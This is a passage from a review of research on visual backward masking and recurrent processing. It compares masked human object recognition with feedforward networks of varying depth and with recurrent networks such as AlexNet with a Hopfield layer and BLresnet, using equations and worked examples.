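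Silencing V1 at that moment stops the mask's signals, but it should also stop V1 from contributing any further to processing the target. The mice still found the target, so they can't have needed prolonged feedback to V1 for this task. The mask seems to have interfered by adding competing signals that regions after V1 failed to separate from the target's. Locating a flash is much easier than recognising an object, though, so feedback to V1 could still matter for recognition. Sixteen people tested on the same illusion performed much as the mice did, but masking may differ among rodents. *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats* reports difficulty finding the human effect in an orientation task.

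### How a mask changes the representation of an object

Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, used masks to find out what recurrence adds to recognizing ordinary objects. People saw photographs of 24 objects against natural backgrounds, each followed after either 17 or 600 milliseconds by a rapid series of textures. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people (EEG) and scanned 27 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is slower but locates activity more precisely.

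They trained classifiers to tell the objects apart from brain activity. They paired masks with objects at random, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising the mask. From about 70 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, the EEG classifiers did better than chance in both conditions. From 110 milliseconds, they did better with the late mask.

The researchers also trained classifiers on one condition and tested them on the other. If an early mask only weakened the brain's response, a classifier that had learned the pattern for an object should still work fairly well. But from 120 milliseconds, classifiers did much worse on the other condition than on the one they were trained on, and the gap was largest at about 200 milliseconds. The early mask had therefore changed the pattern of activity as well as its strength. In the fMRI data, classifiers transferred poorly between conditions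 in the lateral occipital complex, the region where Vanhoyland and colleagues recorded, and not at all in the early visual cortex.

Another analysis tested how long each pattern lasted by training a classifier at one moment and testing it at others. Patterns that persisted were more widespread with the late mask, which fits the monkey recordings.

To find out what kind of features the brain activity represented, Xie and colleagues compared it with activity in AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward image-recognition network. Early layers of such networks respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers to more complex ones. For every pair of the 24 photographs, the researchers measured how different the two patterns of activity were in a brain region and in each layer. They took closer agreement between the two sets of differences as a sign that the region and the layer represented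 more similar features.

The lateral occipital complex, an object region, best matched AlexNet's fourth layer with an early mask and its eighth with a late one. The early visual cortex best matched the second layer in both conditions. The researchers conclude that recurrence shifts the object region from features of medium complexity to more complex ones. They use AlexNet only as a measure of complexity and don't claim that it works like the brain. The shift was only just significant (p = 0.039), and with the early mask the 95% interval for the best layer ran from the fourth to the eighth. A second network, ResNet50, gave broadly similar results.

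These results show what an early mask changes, but attributing the changes to recurrence assumes that the mask affects little else, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge is open to dispute. Classifiers trained and tested within the early-mask condition still worked well, which they take as evidence against the simplest alternative, that the mask merely made the recordings noisier.

But blending and inhibition could also change the pattern for each object. If signals from the photograph become readable at 70 milliseconds, signals from the early mask could arrive from about 90 milliseconds. Both would then be present when the conditions diverge at 110 to 120 milliseconds, so the timing fits lost feedback and interference from the mask equally well.

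These findings partly conflict with evidence that masks often do little harm when an object is in full view. For example, people identified faces 97% of the time at an SOA of 40 milliseconds. Masks may do little harm in such cases because people don't need the whole representation to answer correctly. In the EEG experiment, participants were right 79% of the time with the early mask and 87.5% of the time with the late mask, although their brain activity differed considerably between the two. Xie and colleagues did not test whether the changes they found led to mistakes. The effect of a mask may also depend on whether the brain's initial interpretation is correct.

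### An illusion that appears when the mask comes early

Zhaoping (2026), in *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, tested this idea with pairs of dots on a grey background. In some pairs both dots were black or both were white, and in others one was black and one white. Fifteen trained observers saw a display of many pairs for 10 to 100 milliseconds before a mask of random squares replaced it, and reported whether most pairs tilted clockwise or anticlockwise.

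A pair of dots, one white and one black, can produce an illusion of tilt. A typical V1 neuron responds best to light in one strip of its receptive field and darkness in the strip beside it, and it normally signals an edge that runs along the strips. A white dot on the first strip and a black dot on the second also excite it strongly, although the line between the dots runs across the strips. If later areas receive only this signal, the pair should appear tilted at right angles to its true direction. People usually see this illusion only in peripheral vision.

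Zhaoping proposes that feedback corrects the error in central vision. Higher areas form a hypothesis from the first signals, predict how V1 should respond if it is right, and compare that prediction with V1's actual response. For a mixed pair, the V1 neurons that respond to same-colour pairs at the illusory tilt do not respond, so the prediction fails. If a mask arrives before the comparison, only V1's response to the mask is available, and the illusion should appear in central vision too.

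It did at the shortest duration, 10 milliseconds, where observers judged mixed pairs correctly less than half the time (p = 0.004) and same-colour pairs correctly about 60% of the time. Accuracy on mixed pairs was slightly but not reliably below chance at 20 milliseconds, and nearly perfect at 100. A score below chance means that a specific misleading signal got through, because observers would have guessed and scored about 50% if the mask had only hidden the dots.

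Zhaoping fitted a model in which accuracy depends on a decision signal S:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−S(t))), where S(t) = S_ff(t) + S_fb(t)

Here t is how long the dots were on the screen before the mask, in milliseconds. When S is zero, the observer is guessing, and when S is negative, accuracy falls below 50%. The feedforward part is

S_ff(t) = a [1 − exp(−t / 16.6)]

with a = 0.800 for same-colour pairs and −0.484 for mixed ones, which push the decision the wrong way. The feedback part is

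S_fb(t) = 5.97 H(t) [1 − exp(−(t / T)²)]

where H(t) acts as a switch that turns on at around 16.6 milliseconds. The time constant T is 35.4 milliseconds for same-colour pairs and 90.2 for mixed ones. Putting the fitted values into the equations gives the following results.

| Time before mask | Feedforward signal, mixed pairs | Feedback signal, mixed pairs | Accuracy, mixed pairs | Accuracy, same-colour pairs |
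|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | −0.22 | 0.00 | 45% | 59% |
| 20 ms | −0.34 | 0.25 | 48% | 88% |
| 40 ms | −0.44 | 1.07 | 65% | 99% |
| 60 ms | −0.47 | 2.13 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 100 ms | −0.48 | 4.22 | 98% | Over 99% |

A mask at 40 milliseconds hardly affects same-colour pairs, because the feedback only has to confirm a correct first guess. With mixed pairs, the feedback has to overturn the guess, which takes much longer and may need several rounds of checking, so the same mask causes many errors. Zhaoping suggests that, in general, a mask at about 50 milliseconds seriously impairs performance when the first guess is wrong but has little effect when it is right. This could explain why masks often have little effect on the recognition of clearly visible objects. It also means that good performance under a mask can still depend on feedback. In the fitted model, the feedforward signal alone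 never raises accuracy above 69%, even for same-colour pairs.

The time constants describe how long the dots must be on the screen, not how long signals take to cross the brain. The dots stayed on until the mask appeared, so a longer SOA gave observers both a longer view of the dots and more time to process them.

The model fits the data well, but the fit can't show that the slower signal is feedback, because a fast, misleading feedforward signal followed by a slower, accurate one would obey the same equations. Zhaoping also tested a purely feedforward model with the same number of parameters, which fitted much worse. But that model had only one stage and no way to make S negative, so it could never have produced the illusion.

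The case for feedback therefore depends on other evidence. The theory had predicted that the illusion would normally appear only in peripheral vision, and tracer studies in marmosets have found far denser feedback to the parts of V1 that serve central vision.

### Is masked performance feedforward performance?

No known SOA removes all recurrence while leaving the feedforward sweep intact. When the mask follows within about 30 milliseconds, people may fail because too little information got through in the feedforward sweep. Similarly, in the digit experiment, little activity went beyond the early visual areas at an SOA of 16 milliseconds.

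At an SOA of around 50 milliseconds, the mask disrupts the feedforward sweep less, but short feedback loops have already had time to operate. Feedback to V1 takes roughly 10 to 40 milliseconds, according to estimates collected by Zhaoping. A mask at this SOA is more likely to disrupt slow or repeated exchanges, including the late activity behind the N2 and P3 waves. It may therefore limit the brain-wide ignition described by workspace theory more than the quick exchanges between visual areas that Lamme emphasizes.

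Masked human performance is best treated as performance with less recurrence and poorer evidence. A feedforward network may match it because neither the network nor the person has much recurrence, or because the network's own limits happen to cause as many errors as the mask causes in people. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to vary the SOA and the durations of the target and mask, and compare easy targets with targets on which the first guess is likely to be wrong. A mask that mainly removes recurrence should hurt people most on the targets where a feedforward network also fails, while one that mainly degrades the input should hurt them on easy targets as well.

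## Can a deeper feedforward network stand in for longer processing?

A deeper feedforward network can show how much extra processing helps recognition, but not what happens when a mask interrupts that processing. Since a mask can't interrupt a feedforward network, some researchers use the number of layers as a substitute for processing time. They compare shallow networks with people who see masked images, and deep networks with people who see the same images unmasked.

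### Masking people to match the networks

Before researchers varied depth in this way, they used masking to make human vision comparable with feedforward models. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to sort pictures into aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships. Each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 25 milliseconds and a noise mask for 100 milliseconds. The SOA, the time from the start of the picture to the start of the mask, was therefore 50 milliseconds.

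Kheradpisheh and colleagues chose this delay between image and mask onset so that the mask would disrupt feedback but not the feedforward sweep. By the estimates they used, feedback from the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the object pathway, takes 40 to 60 milliseconds to reach the intermediate area V4 and 80 to 120 to reach V1. Magnetic pulses applied to the visual cortex 30 to 50 milliseconds after an image appears disturb the feedforward sweep, so they expected a mask with a shorter delay to do the same. But feedback travels faster through shorter loops, and they accept that their mask did not completely rule it out.

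The pictures had seven levels of difficulty, set by how much the objects varied in size, position and orientation. On plain grey backgrounds, most of the networks did about as well as people. On natural backgrounds at the hardest level, only two of the seven networks with eight or nine layers matched people, while a 19-layer network did better than people. The networks had some advantage because each readout learned from 1,500 pictures of the same kind, while people had only a few practice trials.

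More layers did not always improve accuracy. When the objects did not vary but appeared on natural backgrounds, most networks were most accurate when the readout used only their second layer.

These results make it hard to say which feedforward network a person viewing masked images should resemble. If masking limits people to a feedforward sweep, that sweep performs better than some eight-layer networks and worse than a 19-layer network. The number of layers is a measure of how much processing an image receives, so later researchers varied it deliberately.

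### Why layers can play the part of time steps

The usual choice for such experiments is the residual network, or ResNet, a feedforward network made of blocks. Each block computes a change to its input and adds the change to that input:

h_n = h_(n−1) + K_n(h_(n−1))

Here h_n is the activity after block n, and K_n is the operation that computes the change. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, point out what happens if every block has the same weights, so that K_n is always the same operation K. Writing I for the operation that leaves its input unchanged, the first two blocks give

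h_1 = (I + K)(h_0)

h_2 = (I + K)(h_1) = (I + K)²(h_0)

and N blocks give

h_N = (I + K)^N (h_0)

where the power means applying the operation N times. Now take a recurrent network with a single layer that updates its own activity by the rule

h(t) = h(t−1) + K(h(t−1))

If the recurrent network starts from the same activity as the ResNet, h(0) = h_0, then its activity after N time steps is also (I + K)^N (h_0). The ResNet is the recurrent network unrolled, with one block for each time step.

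A single number can illustrate the point, although real networks use a nonlinear K and many units. If K(h) = 0.5h and the starting activity is 2, three blocks produce 3, 4.5 and 6.75, and so do three time steps of the recurrent network.

The proof requires the image to enter only once, at the start. With input at later steps, the rule becomes

h(t) = h(t−1) + K(h(t−1)) + x(t)

and the ResNet corresponds to the case where x(t) is zero at every step after the start. A mask would be a later x(t) that is not zero. In the example, a mask that contributes −3 at the second step would change the sequence to 3, 1.5 and 2.25. An ordinary ResNet has no connection through which that −3 could arrive.

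Liao and Poggio also describe a version in which every block receives the input, though they used it to supply the same image throughout. Researchers could use these connections to introduce a mask halfway up the network, but they would then be masking an unrolled recurrent network.

Ordinary ResNets also differ from the networks in the proof because each block has its own weights. To see how much this matters, Liao and Poggio trained networks with and without shared weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Sharing weights reduced accuracy only slightly, and a two-stage recurrent network with shared weights was more accurate than two ResNets without them. The two-stage network's accuracy also rose as they increased the number of time steps from two to ten. However, the recurrent networks worked well only when Liao and Poggio rescaled the activity with separate statistics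 for each step, so the steps were not quite identical.

They take this as support for the idea that very deep networks work well because they imitate recurrence. The visual pathway for objects has only about half a dozen areas, while some ResNets have more than a thousand layers, and recurrence within and between areas could make up the difference. But training doesn't force a ResNet to behave like an unrolled loop. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that networks form a broader class when their layers don't have to share weights, because each layer can then perform a different operation. A ResNet with 34 layers therefore has more computational depth than one with ten, but the extra layers don't necessarily act like recurrence.

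Depth and processing time seem interchangeable in terms of accuracy. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent network that kept processing an image until it reached a set level of confidence. By changing that level, researchers could make the network roughly match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, with the same average amount of computation.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) notes that a recurrent network and its unrolled feedforward version can compute exactly the same things but still differ in important ways in how they are implemented. Masking depends on those differences. Two networks may give the same answer to every still image even though only one has ongoing activity that a second image could disturb.

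### Objects on difficult backgrounds

A cluttered background is a good test of whether depth can replace recurrence, because the brain appears to use recurrence to separate a figure from its surroundings. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) placed cut-out pictures of objects on a white background, on one where the object would normally occur, or on one where it would not. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds before a mask. The researchers gave similar pictures to seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers.

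Both people and networks did worse when the background did not suit the object. The drop was largest in the shallowest networks and much smaller in the deepest. Adding noise to an unsuitable background improved the networks' accuracy, which suggests that features of the background had been misleading them. When the researchers slid a grey square across the pictures, covering the background affected the output of deeper networks less than that of shallower ones.

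Seijdel and colleagues conclude that a deep enough feedforward network can separate objects from backgrounds without a special mechanism. This makes depth a plausible substitute for recurrence, so success on the task is not evidence of recurrence.

The comparison with people has several weaknesses. Every human trial had a mask, so there were no unmasked results to compare with those of the deep networks. People chose from 27 objects, while a network counted as correct if the right answer was among its top five out of 1,000. Guessing would be correct 3.7% of the time for people and 0.5% for networks. The objects were also larger and more central in the pictures shown to the networks than in those shown to people.

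The researchers also tested the CORnet family. The recurrent CORnet-S improved on the feedforward CORnet-Z in much the same way as an 18-layer ResNet improved on a 6-layer one. But CORnet-Z is also shallower than CORnet-S and has a different number of parameters, so the improvement may not come from recurrence.

A second experiment from the same group included unmasked trials. In *On the necessity of recurrent processing during object recognition*, Seijdel, Loke and colleagues (2020) placed 120 pictures of birds, cats, fire hydrants, frisbees and suitcases on four backgrounds: plain grey, and scrambled scenes of low, medium and high complexity. The more complex backgrounds had more edges, arranged less regularly. Sixty-two people saw each of the 480 resulting pictures twice for 34 milliseconds, once followed by a blank screen and once by a series of five masks.

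People were right 96–97% of the time on every background when there was no mask. Masks reduced their accuracy, especially on complex backgrounds. The researchers found this interaction between masking and complexity in an initial 40 people and again in a further 20.

The networks' results looked similar when the researchers varied depth instead of masking. They trained ten copies of each network. When the background changed from plain to the most complex, ResNet-34 lost less accuracy than ResNet-10 in 99 of the 100 possible pairings of copies, and CORnet-S lost less than CORnet-Z in all 100.

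Unmasked performance was so close to perfect that real differences between the backgrounds could have gone undetected. Seijdel and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the accuracy figures that complex backgrounds require recurrence and that the mask removes it.

A mask can widen the accuracy gap between simple and complex backgrounds even if it reduces the signal equally for both. Suppose that accuracy is 1 / (1 + exp(−S)), the form of Zhaoping's model, and that the signal S is 4 for a simple background and 3 for a complex one. Accuracy is then 98% and 95%. If a mask reduces both signals by 2, accuracy falls to 88% and 73%, and the gap grows from 3 points to 15.

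The masks also began as soon as the picture ended, at an SOA of 34 milliseconds, which is within the period when Kheradpisheh and colleagues expected a mask to interrupt the feedforward sweep. Some of the errors on complex backgrounds may therefore reflect poorer evidence from that sweep.

The EEG recordings avoid the problem of near-perfect accuracy, but they don't settle the question. In the 20 people who served as the check, the complexity of the background did not affect the EEG from 92 to 115 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but it did from 120 to 217 milliseconds. Seijdel and colleagues interpret this effect as additional recurrent processing. Yet masking did not significantly change the effect of complexity until 221 to 275 milliseconds. If the effect between 120 and 217 milliseconds was due to recurrence, the mask seems to have left much of that recurrence in place.

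### Comparing depth with brain activity

If layers correspond to processing time, deeper networks should also be better at explaining brain activity, at least when no mask interrupts it. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022), in *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks’ ability*, tested this with usable recordings from 59 of the 62 people in the background experiment. They trained ResNets with 4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers, ten of each from different random starting weights, because networks with the same design can develop different internal activity.

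The networks' accuracy fitted the proposed parallel between depth and processing time. ResNet-34 was nearly perfect on every background, as people were when no mask followed the image. ResNet-10 struggled with more complex backgrounds, as people did when a mask followed. The two shallowest networks did poorly on all backgrounds.

To compare the networks with the brain, the researchers measured how much the 20 combinations of object and background differed from one another in each layer of each network and, at each moment, in the EEG from the back of the head. Xie and colleagues used a similar method with photographs. The researchers then calculated R², the share of the variation in the EEG differences that a network's layers could predict, using people and pictures left out of the fitting.

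They expected depth to help on unmasked trials and make no difference on masked ones. On unmasked trials, the three deeper networks did better than the two shallower ones throughout the tested period of 90 to 250 milliseconds. All five networks had a higher R² on unmasked trials than on masked ones. This difference began at 98 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and slightly later for the others, peaked at about 200 milliseconds, and was larger for the deeper networks.

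Loke and colleagues summarise this as an increase for deep networks that peaked near 200 milliseconds and appeared only without a mask. But in their detailed results, the deeper networks also did better than the shallower ones on masked trials, from about 90 to 122 milliseconds and again from about 174 to 237. The prediction that depth would make no difference on these trials held only between those two periods.

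The brain's response to the masks may also explain the lower R² on masked trials. The networks never received the masks, so this response would lower the R² of any network. If signals take about 70 milliseconds to become readable in the EEG, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment, the response to a mask at 34 milliseconds should appear at about 104 milliseconds, very close to when the difference began. Consistent with this, even ResNet-4 showed a difference, although it has very little depth with which to imitate recurrence.

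Loke and colleagues also infer that brain activity is purely feedforward until about 98 milliseconds, because masking had no effect before then. But a mask can't affect brain activity until its own signals arrive, so any fast recurrence before then would be the same with and without it. Xie and colleagues note that feedforward and recurrent activity overlap soon after the first feedforward sweep, which makes a clean boundary between them unlikely.

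The most serious problem with treating depth as a substitute for time appears in the individual layers. Loke and colleagues added each network's layers to the prediction one by one and looked for the point where R² stopped rising.

| Network | Masked and unmasked trials first differ | Layer at which R² stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-4 | 122 ms | 3 |
| ResNet-6 | 118 ms | 5 |
| ResNet-10 | 102 ms | 5 |
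| ResNet-18 | 98 ms | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 102 ms | 9 |

The second half of each deeper network added nothing to the prediction of the recordings, although it should have helped if later layers corresponded to later processing. Layers 3 to 5 accounted for at least half of what those networks could explain. The advantage of a deep network therefore lay in its early layers. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the third layer of a ResNet-34 can represent different features from that of a ResNet-4.

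Extra depth also soon stopped helping. ResNet-34 did no better than ResNet-18 on unmasked trials. All the networks remained far below the noise ceiling, the highest R² a model could reach given how much recordings differ between people. Loke and colleagues think the networks lack other forms of recurrence found in the brain, such as inhibition and feedback that multiplies a signal instead of adding to it.

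### Different networks or one interrupted system?

A shallow network and a masked person both do less processing, but the network finishes its processing while the mask interrupts the person's. Training has adjusted the shallow network's weights to give the best answer possible with the layers it has, whereas the brain developed to use the full process. A ResNet-10 may therefore do better than a ResNet-34 stopped after ten layers, whose early layers prepare features for later ones.

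Stopping a single network early would be a closer comparison to masking than using separate networks of different depths. Kheradpisheh and colleagues came close to this by attaching a readout to each of the upper layers of their 19-layer network. On natural backgrounds, accuracy was about the same at layers 9 to 11, then rose until layer 16. But they trained a new readout for every layer, while a person has to answer with the same brain whether or not a mask appears. Liao and Poggio trained a recurrent network to answer after ten time steps, and it still worked well when they tested it at anywhere from 6 to 15 steps. Varying the number of steps changes the amount of processing but not the weights, so it avoids the difference in parameters between shallow and deep ResNets.

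Stopping a network early leaves out the mask, which adds signals that compete with the target's. Depth also has no equivalent of SOA, the delay between target onset and mask onset. Researchers can plot accuracy against the number of layers, but each point on that curve comes from a different network, so a steep rise would not show that any one network has a threshold. They also cannot check whether masking leaves the first response to a target unchanged but cuts a later one short, as it does in people.

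Comparing networks of different depths is useful for identifying which images need more processing. Shallow networks have difficulty with complex backgrounds, and so do people when a mask follows the image. *Beyond core object recognition* reports a similar result for occlusion: a mask impaired people's recognition only if part of the object was hidden. This pattern would be expected if a mask mainly removes recurrent processing, but near-perfect scores without a mask can also produce it.

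More processing could also mean collecting more evidence. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people did worse when they saw an object for 40 milliseconds before a mask than when they saw it for 150. The paper suggests that the extra time may allow people to use recurrence, accumulate evidence or move their eyes across the object, and notes that recurrent circuits could be what accumulates the evidence. In the background experiment, the picture lasted 34 milliseconds with or without a mask, so a longer look can't explain the difference between masked and unmasked pictures. But neurons keep firing after an unmasked picture disappears, which gives later stages of processing more evidence to add up.

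To test for disruption, researchers need a network that is still processing the target when the mask arrives. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) describes such a test, in which a recurrent network received the same mask that people saw, at a range of SOAs.

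## What happens when a recurrent network is shown a mask?

A mask makes a recurrent network less accurate at recognising objects, and an early mask reduces accuracy more than a late one, as in people. Two groups have tested this directly. Neither measured whether the network's early responses persist despite the mask while its late responses appear abruptly as the delay between image and mask (the SOA) increases. That is the part of the human pattern that matters most for theories of consciousness.

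### How to mask a network

The procedure follows from the update rule h(t) = f(W h(t−1), x(t)).

1. Train the network and its readout on ordinary images, then freeze all the weights.
2. Present the target for k time steps, so that x(t) is the target from step 1 to step k.
3. Switch the input to the mask at step k + 1 and leave it there for a fixed number of steps.
4. Record the readout's answer at every step.
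5. Repeat for each value of k, up to the point where more time with the target no longer helps.

The SOA is k steps, and the graph of accuracy against k is the network's psychometric function.

The result depends on when researchers read the network's answer. If they always read it at step 8, a mask that starts after step 2 acts on the network for six steps, while one that starts after step 7 acts for only one. Accuracy would then rise with SOA even if the mask erased the target at the same rate whenever it arrived. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the answer a fixed number of steps after the mask starts, but not by taking the best answer from the whole trial, which may come from before the mask.

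The experiment also needs a blank control, in which a plain grey image replaces the mask. Increasing k delays the mask but also shows the network the target for longer, so a rise in accuracy with k doesn't by itself show masking. Suppose accuracy after two steps is 70% with a blank and 40% with a mask, and after six steps it is 75% and 70%. The mask then lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points at the short SOA and 5 at the long one. Researchers can also keep the exposure constant, as in the digit experiment, by showing the target for one step and filling the rest of the SOA with blanks.

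Another control replaces the mask with an unrelated image of equal strength, matched for contrast and the activity it causes in the first layer. If this image does as much harm as the mask, the mask's pattern is unimportant and any strong new input will displace the target. Strength alone can matter a great deal. *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects* describes model neurons shown a grating and then a second one at right angles to it. The second grating reduced the response to the first, more at 64% contrast than at 16%.

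Finally, the readout has to stay the same throughout, because a new readout trained on masked activity could learn to discount the mask and recover target information that the original readout can't use.

### Masking people who see only part of an object

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Hanlin Tang, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues began with an experiment on people. Twenty-one participants sorted pictures of 325 objects into animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. Most pictures showed only scattered fragments of the object, as if through small round holes. There were 40 such pictures of each object, 13,000 in all. Each picture stayed on the screen for 25 to 150 milliseconds and was replaced for half a second by either a noise pattern or, as the blank control, a grey screen. The replacement came immediately, so the exposure and the SOA were the same.

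Without a mask, people were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was, where chance was 20%. The mask affected accuracy for complete objects only at the shortest SOA. For partial objects, it reduced accuracy severely at SOAs up to 100 milliseconds and over a wide range of visibility levels. Shortening the exposure reduced accuracy far more with a mask than without one (p < 10⁻⁸ for the interaction), so shorter exposure alone can't explain the loss.

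The mask had similar effects on objects behind a black occluder and on unfamiliar shapes. Other experiments on people also find that masks mainly hurt difficult recognition. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) tested people on pictures altered in 16 ways and shown for 50 milliseconds. A mask lowered accuracy on the alterations that people found hard but not reliably on the easy ones, and it tended to do more harm on alterations that slowed people down more (r = 0.92). In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019), a mask reduced the help that people got from the scene around an object after exposures of 50 to 100 milliseconds, but not after 200 milliseconds. It had no effect when people saw the object without its scene.

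People recognised complete objects almost perfectly, so the comparison with partial objects has the same weakness as the background experiments.

Tang and colleagues therefore looked for a link between masking and the speed of the brain's response. They used recordings from an earlier study, in which epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes saw partial objects for 150 milliseconds without a mask. They chose two electrodes that responded strongly to one category of object and measured when the voltage peaked for each picture. The delay varied even among pictures of the same object, depending on which fragments were visible. The peak came at 206 milliseconds for one such picture and at 248 milliseconds for another.

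They then showed 650 of the same pictures to 33 other people, with masks at several SOAs, and calculated a masking index for each picture:

MI = 1 − AUC

AUC is the area under the curve of accuracy against SOA, scaled so that perfect accuracy at every SOA gives 1. The index is 0 for a picture that everyone recognises despite the mask and 0.8 for one on which people perform at chance at every SOA. The picture with the early peak had an index of 0.03, and the one with the late peak 0.20.

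For pictures from each electrode's preferred category, the masking index correlated with the neural delay (r = 0.37, p = 0.004), accounting for about 14% of the variation. There was no reliable correlation for the other categories. The index uses only masked trials, so a picture that is hard even without a mask also scores high, but the correlation held after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A stronger relation would have been hard to detect because each delay came from a single trial and the delays and masking scores came from different people.

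The correlation would appear if some pictures needed extra recurrent processing and a mask cut it off. It would also appear if fragments provided weaker evidence, which neurons took longer to add up. Schrimpf (2017) considers the second explanation in *Brain-inspired Recurrent Neural Algorithms for Advanced Object Recognition*, a thesis on the same project. The pictures had equal contrast, and the early visual areas showed no delay, so processing did not slow down everywhere. But Schrimpf accepts that neurons in higher areas may have received weaker input and taken longer to integrate it. A mask would interrupt that integration too, whether or not feedback was involved.

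### A network that completes patterns

The network in these experiments started as AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network. Tang and colleagues trained a readout on complete objects only and tested it on fragments of objects that it had not seen. According to Schrimpf, AlexNet was right 45% of the time on partial objects, compared with 67% for people. They then added loops to the seventh layer, the last before the readout, by connecting each of its 4,096 units to all the others.

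The added loops form a Hopfield network, a design from 1982 that stores patterns as stable states, or attractors. If the activity starts close to a stored pattern, repeated updates pull it the rest of the way. The starting state and the update rule are

h(0) = sign(W₆₇ a₆)

h(t) = satlins(W_h h(t−1))

Here a₆ is the activity of the sixth layer and W₆₇ holds the weights from the sixth layer to the seventh. The sign function converts each unit's value to 1 or −1. The satlins function leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets values outside that range to the nearer limit. The researchers calculated the loop weights W_h from the layer's responses to complete objects, not partial ones, so that each of those responses became an attractor.

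A toy network with four units that stores the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) shows how this works. The weight between two units is 0.5 if they have the same sign in the pattern and −0.5 if they have opposite signs, and each unit also has a weight of 0.5 to itself. A fragment of the object produces (1, 1, 1, −1), in which the third unit is wrong. At the next step, that unit receives −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which corrects it, and the other units keep their values.

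A mask now adds (−1, −1, 1, 0) to the activity for one moment. If it arrives before the first update, the activity becomes (0, 0, 2, −1), and two updates later the network has settled on (−1, −1, 1, 1), the reverse of the stored pattern. If it arrives one step later, after the network has completed the pattern, the activity becomes (0, 0, 0, −1), and two updates restore the stored pattern. In an attractor network, the response to a single image can therefore switch abruptly from wrong to right as SOA increases, even if accuracy averaged over thousands of images rises smoothly.

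In the real network, Tang and colleagues repeated the update until no unit changed sign. Accuracy on partial objects rose to 57%. Over the same steps, the network's pattern of accuracy across individual objects became more like people's. Schrimpf adds that accuracy peaked at about step 16 and then fell slightly, apparently because the network settled into stable states that matched no object for some pictures. The loops did not reliably help when less than 10% of the object was visible.

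The researchers masked the network by giving AlexNet the noise pattern that people had seen and feeding its sixth layer's response into the recurrent layer after a certain number of steps. Accuracy was 58% when the mask came at step 256 and 37% when it came at step 2. Guessing would give 20% for both the network and people.

The early mask seems to have corrupted the information the network already had, as well as stopping the recurrent processing. Stopping the recurrence alone should have reduced accuracy to roughly the 45% that AlexNet achieved without loops, but accuracy fell to 37%. The comparison is not exact, because turning the starting values into 1 or −1 also changes the activity. Still, the result resembles the mixture of lost recurrence and interference that masks seem to cause in the brain.

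The mechanism is hard to describe more precisely because the update rule has no term for new input, and the paper's main text doesn't specify how the mask's signals combined with the ongoing activity. The paper also doesn't report a control with an unrelated image of equal strength.

The time of the readout may also have contributed. Schrimpf describes a second version of the network, whose loops learned to turn the response to a partial object into the response to the complete one. It ran for four steps, and accuracy fell from 70% with a mask at step 4 to 25% with a mask at step 1. The network always gave its answer at step 4, so an earlier mask also had more time to affect it.

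To plot this network and people on one graph, Tang and colleagues let step 0 stand for 25 milliseconds and step 256 for 150, so each step is about half a millisecond. They say the two scales are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, set one step of a different recurrent network at 25 milliseconds, about fifty times as long. Because the conversion can vary this much, an overlap between human and network curves along the time axis means little, and only the shapes of the curves can be informative.

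### Streams of images and busy backgrounds

In AlexNet with a Hopfield layer, all the recurrence is at the top. In *Lateral recurrence supports dynamic object recognition*, Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues built BLresnet, which has recurrence at every stage and can take in a new image at each step. Many earlier recurrent networks could not run for more steps than they were trained on, because they rescaled their activity with separate statistics for each step. BLresnet uses one set of statistics for all steps, which keeps it fairly stable over longer sequences.

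The design comes from the ResNet. In a standard ResNet block, two operations in a row compute the change to the input. BLresnet keeps the first operation, F, as a feedforward step and turns the second, L, into a loop. In outline, if u(t) is the input to a block, then

r(t) = F(u(t)) + L(r(t−1))

and the block passes on u(t) + r(t). The loops are all lateral, and they contribute nothing at the first step.

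Sörensen and colleagues trained two versions, BLresnet18 and BLresnet34, which have as many parameters as ResNets with 18 and 34 layers. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and showed each photograph for eight steps. Between the first step and the last, accuracy rose from 38% to 72% for BLresnet34 and from 3% to 68% for BLresnet18.

The first test used rapid streams of photographs, in which each picture masks the one before. Thirty-six people read the name of a category, such as "flowers", and then watched a stream in which each picture lasted 13, 40, 80 or 160 milliseconds. They then said whether a picture from that category had appeared. The networks received the same streams, with a varying number of steps for each picture.

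The networks had not learned categories such as "smiling couple", so the researchers made a prototype for each category by combining the network's responses to ten pictures from the web. At every step, they measured how well the network's output correlated with the prototype. They used the highest correlation in each stream as evidence that the target had appeared, and calculated d′ by comparing these values between streams with and without a target.

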